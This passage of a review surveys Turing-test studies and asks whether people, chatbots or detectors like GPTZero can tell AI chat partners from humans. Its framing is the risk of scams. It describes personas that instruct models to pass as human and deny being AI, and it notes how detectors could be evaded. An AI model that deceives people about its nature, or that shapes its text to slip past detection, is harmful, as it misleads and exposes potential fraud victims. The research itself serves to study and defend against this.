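GPT-4.5 and LLaMA were given the same persona, but GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMA won 56%, a difference too large to be chance. The instructions can't explain that difference, so something in how each model carried them out must have mattered, such as how well it stayed in character when a judge said something unexpected. The comparison doesn't show how much of the win rate comes from the instructions and how much from the model. The longer games don't show this either, because the win rates of GPT-5 and LLaMA were too close.

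Jones and Bergen also argue that needing instructions does not disqualify a machine, because every AI system needs some. People wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, and a language model with no prompt would fail by saying that it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, removing the need for a persona prompt. These are reasonable points about what should count as passing. For fraud, a method that works is more worrying if it is also easy to use. In the university's announcement, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt the models to this standard, and because LLaMA is free to download, a person can run it without going through a company that might notice.

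In these experiments, the version without a persona was told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but it still usually lost. Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear human but are less able to figure out for themselves how to do it.

### Newer models

That limitation may already be gone. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test they ran in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own role instructions, adding only a rule about answer length. The 36 judges did no better than chance. With so few final verdicts, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model, but GPT-5.2 still did far better than the models without a persona in San Diego.

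Live tests of recent models are scarce, partly because recruiting people and publishing results take longer than releasing a model. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 before the journal version of Jones and Bergen's study appeared. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reported a three-party experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in November 2026, when the version used had also been deprecated. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and witness, and the people still sometimes took the models for human.

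## A test without a time limit that judges nearly always won

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party test at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which 36 of 37 judges picked out the machine. The test differed from the one in San Diego mainly in having no time limit. In San Diego, judges were right in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. The Canterbury result is the strongest evidence so far that people can tell when they are chatting with an AI. Even allowing for the small number of games, judges like those at Canterbury would probably be right at least 86% of the time.

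The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. The team revised the paper in August 2026, but the games date from before January 2025, so the result does not describe current systems.

### How the game worked

Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing's 1950 text as closely as possible. Each judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and one to the AI. Judges had to wait for a reply before sending another message, but could chat for as long as they liked. To give a verdict, they stuck a note saying "HUMAN" on one laptop and "COMPUTER" on the other. The decision became final when they left and closed the door.

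The judges had practised on a dummy chatbot with a few stock remarks about rugby and being hungry. Nobody played more than once. The players' average age was 22, and the team excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines.

The AI's instructions matter for interpreting the result. GPT-4-Turbo was told that it was a human student at Canterbury and could choose a unisex name and a personality. It had to write in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation. Formal language is an odd match for frequent errors, and few students write formally to each other in a chat. By contrast, the persona in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) called for slang and very short replies.

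The Canterbury prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing. A language model can't delay its replies by itself, so unless the software delayed them, as the San Diego software did, they may have arrived faster than a person could type them.

### The man who posed as a woman

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 rounds of the game Turing started from, in which a man tries to pass as a woman. They used these rounds as their benchmark because Turing compared the machine's score with the man's. On this reading, a machine passes if judges are no better at identifying it than at identifying the man.

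This benchmark can be easier or harder to meet than 50%. If judges caught the man in 70% of games, a machine they also caught in 70% would pass, because it deceived them as often as he did. If they caught him in 30%, a machine they caught in 50% would fail.

Of the 37 judges, 16 (43%) identified the man. With so few games, the true figure could be from about 27% to 60%, so it is not detectably different from guessing. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that, in conditions like theirs, experimenters could use 50% as the benchmark and skip the second game.

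The choice of benchmark can't explain the disagreement with San Diego, because GPT-4-Turbo fails by either standard and GPT-4.5 with a persona passes by either. The 50% benchmark is also more useful for judging whether a reader can notice an AI, which has little to do with how well men imitate women. The philosopher Marco Giunti likewise uses 50% as the benchmark for a three-party test in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test: A Critical Analysis* (2025).

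### How long the judges took

Games with the AI lasted about 14 minutes on average, and games with the man about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit in earlier tests comes from a misreading of Turing, who mentioned five minutes in a prediction, and that it discourages judges from probing further. Giunti reads the five minutes as a maximum, so a shorter test would still count.

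Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different result to the lack of a time limit, but their data give this explanation little support. Game length did not predict whether the judge was right. This is weak evidence about AI games, since only one judge got the AI game wrong. Judges also decided when to stop, so a long game may just mean the judge was unsure.

The games with the man are more informative because those judges did no better than guessing, even though they also had unlimited time and took about ten minutes longer on average. Extra time evidently doesn't help much when the witness is convincing and the judge doesn't know what to look for.

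### Two smaller tests

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, and judges identified the machine in nine. According to Giunti, the tests involved five teachers and five students, and judges chatted with the two witnesses one after the other. Each test took about seven minutes, but it is unclear exactly what that time covered. Guessing would produce nine or more correct answers out of ten only about 1% of the time, so these judges could probably tell the machine from the human to some extent. But their true accuracy could have been as low as 56%, and the tests used a single prompt.

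The judges said they recognised ChatGPT-4 because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. A persona that feigns ignorance is meant to remove this clue.

The other test comes from Ariel University in Israel. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that AI systems pass because the usual tests are too easy. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compared a "simple" test with an "enhanced" one.

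In the simple test, a judge chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, the judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human witness each received instructions for only their own role and had to pass a short quiz. If the judge was right, a bonus doubled both people's pay from $0.50 to $1, so the human witness had a reason to help.

| AI's instructions | Simple test, judges correct | Enhanced test, judges correct |
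|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The two columns measure different things. In the simple test, the partner was always an AI, so the percentages are hit rates with no matching false alarm rate. A judge who tends to assume partners are human would score badly there, even with some ability to tell AIs from people. In the enhanced test, the same judge has to pick one of two partners as the AI, so part of the improvement may come from the change of format. Rahimov and colleagues also changed the time limit, the quiz and the bonus together, so their experiment can't show which of these helped.

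The model was Llama 3.2 1B, about 1/400 the size of the LLaMA model used in San Diego. When given a persona, it still fooled 29% of the judges in the enhanced test. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might produce different results.

### Why San Diego's judges did so much worse

The table puts these results next to three from San Diego.

| Test | AI witness | Length of game | Correct verdicts |
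|---|---|---|---|
| Canterbury | GPT-4-Turbo, formal style | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | 90% |
| Enhanced test | Llama 3.2 1B, no persona | 5 minutes | 93% |
| Enhanced test | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | 71% |
| San Diego, students | GPT-4o, no persona | Up to 5 minutes | 83% |
| San Diego, students | GPT-4.5, persona | Up to 5 minutes | 31% |
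| San Diego, Prolific | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 41% |

Temtsin and colleagues favour time as the explanation for the judges' success, but the fifteen-minute replication in San Diego weakens that explanation considerably. Judges there had slightly longer than the average Canterbury judge took with the AI, and they still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMA. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for tests that use the 50% benchmark, and fifteen minutes falls within that range. Judges also did well in several of the short tests. The replication did not test whether it helps to let judges continue until they feel sure, since everyone had to stop at fifteen minutes.

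The judges' motivation may explain some of the gap. San Diego's players went through several rounds online, switching between the roles of judge and witness. Rahimov and colleagues criticise this arrangement and note that nobody took a quiz or earned a bonus for being right. People in their enhanced test exchanged about 14 messages per conversation, against eight in San Diego's five-minute games, which suggests they tried harder. Rahimov and colleagues say the Canterbury study had no quiz or bonus either. It had no bonus, but the Canterbury team did check that all the players could name their role.

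ELIZA's results give a rough idea of how much carelessness could matter. It won 23% of its five-minute games in San Diego, while GPT-4-Turbo won only 3% at Canterbury. GPT-4-Turbo is unlikely to be that much worse than ELIZA at seeming human, so San Diego's judges were probably less careful on the whole, although some had a reason for choosing ELIZA. But carelessness can't explain a win rate well above 50%, like GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen leave to future work whether paying judges for correct answers would make them more discerning.

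The effect of the setting is harder to assess. A quiet room, a practice session and a single game could all help a judge concentrate. The AI also claimed to be a student at the judge's own university, which gave the judge something to check. But San Diego's students also shared a campus with their human witnesses, and most of them still chose GPT-4.5 as the human. At Canterbury, the judges who faced the man had the same kind of room and practice but did no better than chance. The setting may have helped people notice a flawed imitation, but it did not make them good at detecting deception in general.

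The remaining differences, the model and its persona, probably account for most of the gap. The San Diego witness most similar to the Canterbury machine was GPT-4o without a persona, an OpenAI model only a few months newer. Students identified it as the machine in 83% of games, within five minutes. That is modestly below Canterbury's 97%, and some of the difference could be chance. The drop was much larger when the same group of students faced GPT-4.5 with a persona, which they identified in 31% of games under the same time limit, setting and pay.

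It is less clear how much the model and the persona each contributed. The persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, passed in 54% of its games with a casual persona in the 2024 two-party test, so the older models could do better than GPT-4-Turbo did at Canterbury. The two teams also chose their witnesses differently. Jones and Bergen kept whatever had fooled people best in earlier trials. Temtsin and colleagues looked for a chatbot that would deny being a bot, state a gender and stay in character for ten exchanges, and they picked GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper.

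To separate the two influences, someone would have to give GPT-4-Turbo the slangy persona in an untimed game, or give a newer model Canterbury's formal instructions. But newer models may not need a researcher to find the right persona, since GPT-5.2 wrote its own for the Finnish test.

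## Judges with local knowledge, acquaintance or practice

Jones and Bergen attribute the San Diego students' greater accuracy to what they had in common with their human witnesses. If that is right, judges might do even better when they share a first language, a home town or years of friendship with the human witness. Practice with feedback, which the San Diego students did not have, might also help. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test these ideas. Most are small, and the AI systems they use range from free models that run on modest hardware to GPT-5.2.

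### A shared language

Before running their test, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that Finnish judges would detect GPT-5.2. Language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier imitation game between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

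Each of the 36 people who finished the experiment was a judge and a witness at the same time. A judge typed a question, saw a human's answer and the model's answer together, chose the one they thought was the human's, and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

Of the 178 judgements made along the way, 37% were correct and 39% were wrong. The rest counted as undecided because the judge had marked them "uncertain". Of the 36 final verdicts, 47% were correct and 44% were wrong. These games were longer than the ones at Canterbury, which is further evidence that unlimited time does not explain the judges' success there. (Some of the time in Finland went on answering other people's questions, though.)

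Segersven and Henttonen then sorted the judgements by the evidence each judge relied on. The score in the table is the share of correct judgements minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 means judges were right and wrong equally often.

| Evidence the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
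| Known or supposed limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

When judges went by language, they were wrong 20 more times than they were right. In the other 120 judgements, they were right 16 more times than they were wrong. The judges may therefore have had a modest ability to spot the model, which they cancelled out by relying on its language.

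The judges erred more in how they read the answers than in what they asked. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. The first answer said not to worry so much about what others think, and the second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the content and chose the first answer as the human's because it was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 judgements. Only two of those judgements were correct, and 15 were wrong.

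In imitation games between people, language has consistently been the most accurate clue, because outsiders tend to make mistakes in a group's way of speaking. GPT-5.2 did not have that weakness. It wrote itself instructions to use everyday expressions, incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and to avoid sounding like a textbook or being constantly friendly.

The categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the judgements. The score for knowledge of AI's limits comes from only 24 judgements and could be due to chance. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer, so judges could not use length as a clue.

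### A shared place

Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, recruited 230 people from one county in the American Midwest, about half of whom considered themselves local. Each judge chatted with one partner who claimed to be a local of the judge's own town, and tried to work out whether that was true. Afterwards, the judge also said whether the partner was a human or an AI. The partner was another participant in 85 chats, and in 60 it was GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or LLaMA 2 70B, instructed to pose as a local.

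Judges recognised the AI in 46 of the 60 chats, or 77%, but also mistook 37 of the 85 human partners for AIs. These two rates give a d′ of about 0.89, almost the same as the 0.87 in "Human or Not?", where the players were strangers with no particular place in common.

| Judges | AI partners called AI | Human partners called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locals | 24 of 30 (80%) | 22 of 45 (49%) | 0.87 |
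| Non-locals | 22 of 30 (73%) | 15 of 40 (38%) | 0.94 |

Locals caught slightly more AIs than non-locals did, but only because they were more suspicious of everyone. This is a weak test of local knowledge, because the "non-locals" had lived in the same county for more than four years on average and may have known enough to ask good questions. A judge who had never been to the county might have done worse.

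The judges mistook 30 of the 41 non-local humans who posed as locals for real ones, but only 25 of the 60 AIs. People who had lived in the area for a few years could answer questions about it well enough to pass as locals, while these models, from 2023 and early 2024, often could not. Gao and colleagues report that judges complained of vague descriptions of places and a lack of personal memories. A current system with web search would probably do better on restaurants and street names, but it would still have to invent the memories.

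### Friends and relatives

Acquaintance seems to help more, at least when the AI is pretending to be someone the judge knows. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The AIs imitated 12 people and had access to their past messages. Some had a sample conversation in their prompt, while others had further training on the person's messages.

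The real people passed in 71% of their chats. The best AI, a small Llama model with further training and a searchable store of the person's memories, passed in 44%, which gives a d′ of about 0.68. The best model that had only a prompt and the memory store, a version of Claude, passed in 25%. GPT-4o passed in 5%, compared with 77% with a casual persona in San Diego. The prompts were different, so acquaintance can't explain the whole difference, but an invented stranger is clearly much easier to play than a particular friend, because a stranger can have any personality and any past.

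Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. Only how often judges texted the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted their accuracy. Most of these judges were computer science students, so the finding may not apply to the public. The link with AI experience also conflicts with the San Diego results, where familiarity with chatbots made no consistent difference.

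Shi and colleagues also report that judges consistently caught the AI when they asked about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about conditions at their partner's location. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, and neither did most attempts to make the model drop its instructions. Questions about current events worked because the models lacked up-to-date information, which web search can now supply.

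Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared friends and strangers more directly by showing both groups the same replies. Seven friends of a volunteer and five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked the volunteer's real answers against several AI imitations. The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation, while the strangers preferred some of the imitations. This is weak evidence, because there were so few judges and they read only single replies, but it agrees with Shi and colleagues' result.

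The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues ran with Gemini 1.5 Pro, was harder for the judges. The model imitated the study's lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography he wrote for the purpose. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They chatted with him and the AI together for up to ten minutes, believing the impostor was another friend, and then judged which one was really him.

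The judges chose correctly in 13 of 20 games. That score is consistent with either guessing or a real ability to tell, since the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. It is also compatible with Shi and colleagues' experiment, whose d′ of 0.68 would, under the usual assumptions, give about 68% in a side-by-side comparison. In another ten games, the AI competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges chose the AI seven times, which could also be chance.

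Friends may be poor at this task whether the impostor is a person or an AI. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran the game with only human players, judges picked out their real friend from an impostor in 17 of 30 games. The rules made the task harder by setting a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and in the games between people, judges risked losing their prize if they asked unrelated personal questions. These rules removed most of the advantage of a shared past. The shared past still came up in one game, when the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not pick up on the reference, and the judge chose correctly.

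Other judges noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, though he usually saved it for the end. Only someone who had read a lot of his messages could have noticed that "let's gooooo" was in the wrong place.

### Practice

The best evidence that people can learn to detect AI in live chat comes from *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of middle-school pupils at a summer camp in the United States. In each game, three pupils shared an anonymous group chat with three AI players, each of which imitated one of them. The game had three rounds. In each round, the players chatted for 100 seconds, then the pupils voted on whom to remove, and a player left if a majority agreed. At the end of the game, the pupils found out which players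 were AI.

On the first day, 79.3% of votes were for an AI, and on the second day 86.7%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a pupil choosing at random among the other five players would have been right 60% of the time in the first round, and each pupil could easily recognise the AI that was claiming to be them. But once the group has removed an AI, a random choice is right only 50% of the time, so improving within a game is harder than it seems.

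A difference this large between the two days would turn up by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10). A more detailed analysis of 215 votes gives somewhat stronger evidence that the pupils learned. Their accuracy rose from round to round and started higher on the second day. The AIs had not become easier to spot, since on the second day they had more personal information and sounded more like the pupils. Two researchers who read the transcripts without time pressure were about 92% accurate on both days.

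The pupils also changed their approach. At first, some had voted out other children for using correct spelling and grammar. By the second day, messages that tested for knowledge the AI could not have rose from 3% to 15% of the sample. One pupil asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI answered six, when everyone in the room knew there were three. Messages coordinating votes also roughly doubled, and random chatter fell sharply.

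It isn't clear how much of this learning was about AI in general. All the AI players ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which repeated itself and wrote messages about four times as long as the pupils'. The pupils may have learned to recognise that model's habits, as well as how to play the game. They also influenced one another's votes, and Schumacher and colleagues had no comparison group that came back on the second day without having practised.

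Practice did not make judges more accurate in Shi and colleagues' experiment, although they had about nine chats each and learned the truth after every one. The pupils had met the same kind of bot repeatedly, but these judges faced several differently built imitations of people they knew, so a lesson from one chat may not have helped in the next.

Some evidence from outside live chat suggests that people can improve. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), readers of written conversations between patients and clinicians were right 55% of the time without a hint and 68% with one. The hint helped them identify 52% of the AI patients instead of 32% without mistaking more of the human patients for AI, so it made them better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. With fake speech, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), accuracy rose from 67% to 71%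 with repeated attempts and stopped improving after about 20.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* is another example of how much accuracy can depend on a particular bot's habits. In its three-minute group chats, people's overall accuracy was 72%, but half of the players they marked as human were AIs. The AIs ran on small, freely available models, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. Thirteen of the 17 people had a background in computing and scored 73%, but there were too few others to tell whether that background helped. The results also don't show whether people improved as they played.

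### What a scammer's target can use

A person who gets a message from a stranger has no shared past to ask about. Acquaintance is useful when a scammer pretends to be a relative or friend who urgently needs money. The target may know things the scammer can't find out, and the scammer has to imitate a writing style the target already knows.

Knowledge of a place is slightly more useful, but the scammer decides where the invented person lives. Claiming to work abroad carries less risk of being exposed than claiming to be from the target's town. The pupils' questions worked because everyone was sitting in the same room, whereas a target can't check what a stranger in another city says about the weather or the colour of a wall.

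Targets also get little useful practice. The pupils learned who the AIs were at the end of each game, whereas a person who ignores a suspicious message usually never finds out who or what sent it. Someone who replies may discover the scam only after losing money, and even then may not learn whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. Anti-scam training could provide this feedback, but it would have to keep up with the systems that scammers use. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language, for example, relied on a sign that may have worked against older models.

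## Whether a second reader, human or machine, does better

Someone who doubts a stranger's messages can show them to a friend or paste them into a chatbot. The friend can read the whole conversation calmly, without hoping it is genuine, but can't ask the stranger questions or see how long each reply took.

### A friend reading the chat

Rathi and colleagues tested readers of this kind alongside the live games in which students at UC San Diego questioned GPT-4o. They recruited 50 more students from the same population, and each read 50 of the conversations. Readers said whether each witness was human or AI, and did not find out whether they were right.

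The readers were right 60% of the time and the live judges 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups recognised about the same share of the human witnesses, but the readers caught slightly fewer of the AIs (53%, against 60% for the live judges). Being able to ask questions apparently gave the live judges little advantage, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask.

The readers did especially badly with the casually prompted GPT-4o. They judged it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. This is stronger evidence than the live games gave that it seemed more human than people do (p = 0.001), although the readers judged the same conversations. The readers were probably paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

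A second opinion helps most when the second person makes different mistakes. Readers gave the same verdict as the live judge 68% of the time, but given how accurate each was, they would have agreed only about 54% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated. A witness that fooled the live judge therefore tended to fool the reader too, so a friend's agreement should reassure a scam target less than it might seem to.

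Readers did much worse in an earlier version of the study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), where they were right 48.6% of the time and live judges 64.8%. But the two groups came from different populations and agreed on only 55% of verdicts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and AIs write, which would help a reader make sense of the questions someone else chose to ask. This is plausible, though the AI witnesses also differed between the two studies. At best, it suggests that a friend with a similar background will do about as well as the target of a scam.

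Recognizing AI writing doesn't seem to be any easier when people read a group discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people two Reddit discussions side by side, one real and one written by a language model. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks picked the real one 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other discussion, and 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no individual personas.

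Readers were not reliably more accurate on longer discussions. Accuracy was highest for discussions of eight comments and close to chance for those of sixteen, perhaps because readers lost focus.

Bouleimen and colleagues also looked at how the best readers, the 58 people who scored at least 80%, had spotted the AI. Most mentioned style, especially a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. But participants judged only about six pairs each. Even if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right, around 50 of the 203 would have scored that high by luck. The 58 may not have been much more perceptive than the rest, so their tips are weak evidence of what works.

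### Signs that people overlook

Readers might fail to spot an AI because its messages contain nothing that gives it away, or because the readers miss signs that are there. A better reader could help in the second case.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*, which reports experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. The judges read a short story involving something like deception or irony, followed by two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to do the same task using features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition.

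The statistical model was right about 98% of the time with GPT-4's answers and 93% with GPT-5's, so the text contained signs of whether a person or an AI wrote it. People used those signs only partly. Their d′ for picking the AI's answer was 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. For picking the human's answer, it was 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5.

As a judge, GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. It treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of an AI and typing errors as a sign of a person. GPT-4 was a much worse judge, and when it had to pick the human's answer, it usually picked the AI's.

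A machine can notice things in a text that most people miss, but the answers in this experiment were not disguised. The San Diego persona prompt, by contrast, bans apostrophes and sentence-ending full stops, which removes some of the punctuation GPT-5 relied on.

### Asking a chatbot

Rathi and colleagues also gave the San Diego conversations to GPT-4o, which was right 49% of the time. They concluded that it was a significantly worse judge than people, but the separate rates for AI and human witnesses suggest a different interpretation.

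| Judge | AIs called AI | Humans called AI | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 60% | 29% | 64% | 0.81 |
| People reading the chats | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading the chats | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 |

GPT-4o distinguished AIs from humans about as well as the human readers did, but it was heavily biased towards answering "human". This lowered its accuracy because almost two thirds of the conversations involved an AI. Its rare "AI" verdicts were fairly informative, since AIs received them three times as often as people did. Its "human" verdicts meant little, since three quarters of the AIs also received them.

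GPT-4o judged the witness with the casual persona to be human 95% of the time, slightly more often than it judged real people to be human, so even its "AI" verdicts were useless against this persona. It was more likely than the human judges to give an informal tone or humour as a reason for answering "human", and the persona was prompted to use an informal tone.

Chatbots can be poor at spotting other AIs even when they ask their own questions. For *When machines judge humanness* (*Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, 2026), researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven language models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, act as judges. Each could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. The judges caught the AI in only three of the 98 tests with AI partners.

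Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that all three catches came from the 49 tests in which the AI partner had only brief instructions to act human. The judges caught none of the partners with a detailed persona, which Sada El-Balad describes as a somewhat reserved 21-year-old who runs, plays jazz and makes the odd spelling mistake.

The judges recognised real people in 123 of 140 tests, but would have done better by answering "human" every time. They failed to recognise the human in 12% of those tests and called the partner an AI in only 3% of tests with an AI partner, so they were more suspicious of people than of machines. The 140 tests involved only 20 volunteers, so a few who wrote oddly could have changed the 12% figure considerably. The judges' most common reasons were about whether the partner's personality and emotions seemed authentic.

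The models in the Paris study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones judge better. *Inverse Turing Bench* tested how well a range of models could pick the human witness from pairs of conversations in San Diego's three-party games. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did best among the general-purpose models. The table compares them with the people who judged the same games live.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
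|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Live human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Both models nearly always identified an AI without a persona, but they did only a little better than guessing when the AI had one. They still did better than the live judges, who usually chose the wrong partner. Accuracy also depends heavily on which chatbot does the judging. GPT-5.1 scored up to 68%, GPT-4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time.

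These scores probably overstate how much a chatbot could help a target, who usually has only one conversation to paste in. When GPT-4o saw one conversation at a time, it hurt its score by leaning towards "human", which a judge choosing between two conversations can't do. Under the usual assumptions, a judge that is right 59% of the time when comparing two conversations would be right about 56% of the time with single ones, even without that leaning.

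### Specialised detectors

The best judge in *Inverse Turing Bench* was GPTZero, a commercial AI-writing detector. It picked the right conversation in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witness's messages. The paper describes GPTZero as measuring how likely a language model would be to produce the same words. Text that a model would be very likely to produce probably came from a model. GPTZero's accuracy held up against the personas, which change the tone of the messages but apparently not how predictable the words are.

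GPTZero scored only 59% on ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time. ELIZA's stock phrases don't come from a language model, so they lack the patterns GPTZero detects. This hardly matters for someone targeted by a scammer today, but GPTZero might also miss a new kind of language model. DetectGPT, another detector that uses word probabilities, did no better than guessing.

Other work also suggests that disguised messages keep some statistical traces. *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026) describes a study of nine freely available models that wrote replies on social media. Trained classifiers distinguished these replies from human ones with 70–80% accuracy, even after the researchers tuned the models to imitate users. The most persistent difference was in emotional tone.

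When GPTZero classified conversations one at a time, its accuracy fell to 77%. This figure is more relevant to a scammer's target, and it is higher than any group of people achieved in San Diego. But the target would also need to know how often the tool wrongly flags real people, which cannot be calculated from overall accuracy alone.

There are other reasons for caution. The San Diego judges were trying to expose an AI, so their conversations may contain more clues than an ordinary chat with a stranger. All the disguised witnesses had the same persona. The best judges were newer models than the witnesses, and may have seen writing by the witness models during training. An operator who knows which detector people use could test messages on it before sending them.

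### Why people recognise AI self-descriptions so well

People do much better with some kinds of writing. Psychologists at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz asked 70 people and seven chatbots to describe themselves in German by answering questions such as what they hoped for in the future. Ten people and six chatbots then judged who had written each text. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that the human judges were right about 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%. Half of the 140 texts came from chatbots, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, so guessing would have scored 50%.

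The chatbots wrote in something close to their usual style. The judges recognised the AI texts mostly because these were longer, more stilted and more technical than the human ones. The judges were less accurate when the researchers compared texts of similar length.

A deceiver can easily remove these clues. The San Diego persona kept most replies under five words, which left little room to be long-winded or technical. *A moral Turing test* describes a direct test of such changes. The researchers took an older OpenAI model's answers to moral dilemmas and had GPT-3.5 shorten them, add typing errors and imitate human examples. Readers then found it harder to tell that the answers came from an AI.

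AI writing can be hard to recognise even when nobody has tried to disguise it, if readers like its usual style. Watson's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* reports that about 900 people each read two short stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and fewer than half correctly identified which was which. The psychologist Deena Weisberg, who ran the experiments with Sydney Sears, thinks people preferred the AI's story because it was clearer and more direct, and assumed that the better story must be the human's.

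## When nobody says that an AI may be present

In most of the experiments so far, judges knew from the start that their partner might be a machine. They could ask trick questions, and they read every reply with suspicion. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually has no such warning.

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction or a warning from a friend. This is sensible as long as most messages are honest, because checking every one would take a lot of effort. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to identity, arguing that people take a fluent, responsive partner to be human unless something makes them doubt it.

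Presuming that a chat partner is human could make people less willing to answer "AI", which would leave d′ unchanged. It could also lower d′ by stopping them from looking for evidence, since few people test a partner they don't suspect.

### Ten minutes with undisclosed AI teammates

Yan and colleagues recruited 786 people through Prolific and put them in groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Each group ranked items salvaged from a plane crash by their survival value, decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. The researchers said everyone would be working with other participants, but didn't mention that some teammates could be AI. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members.

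The AI teammates were prompted to write casually, in no more than 20 words, with small mistakes and some lowercase. They were also told to laugh it off if anyone asked whether they were an AI. About half were supportive and praised other people's ideas, and the rest were contrarian and criticized them. Software checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and had the AI post about half the time, which comes to about 12 messages in ten minutes. The average for all group members, human and AI, was about the same.

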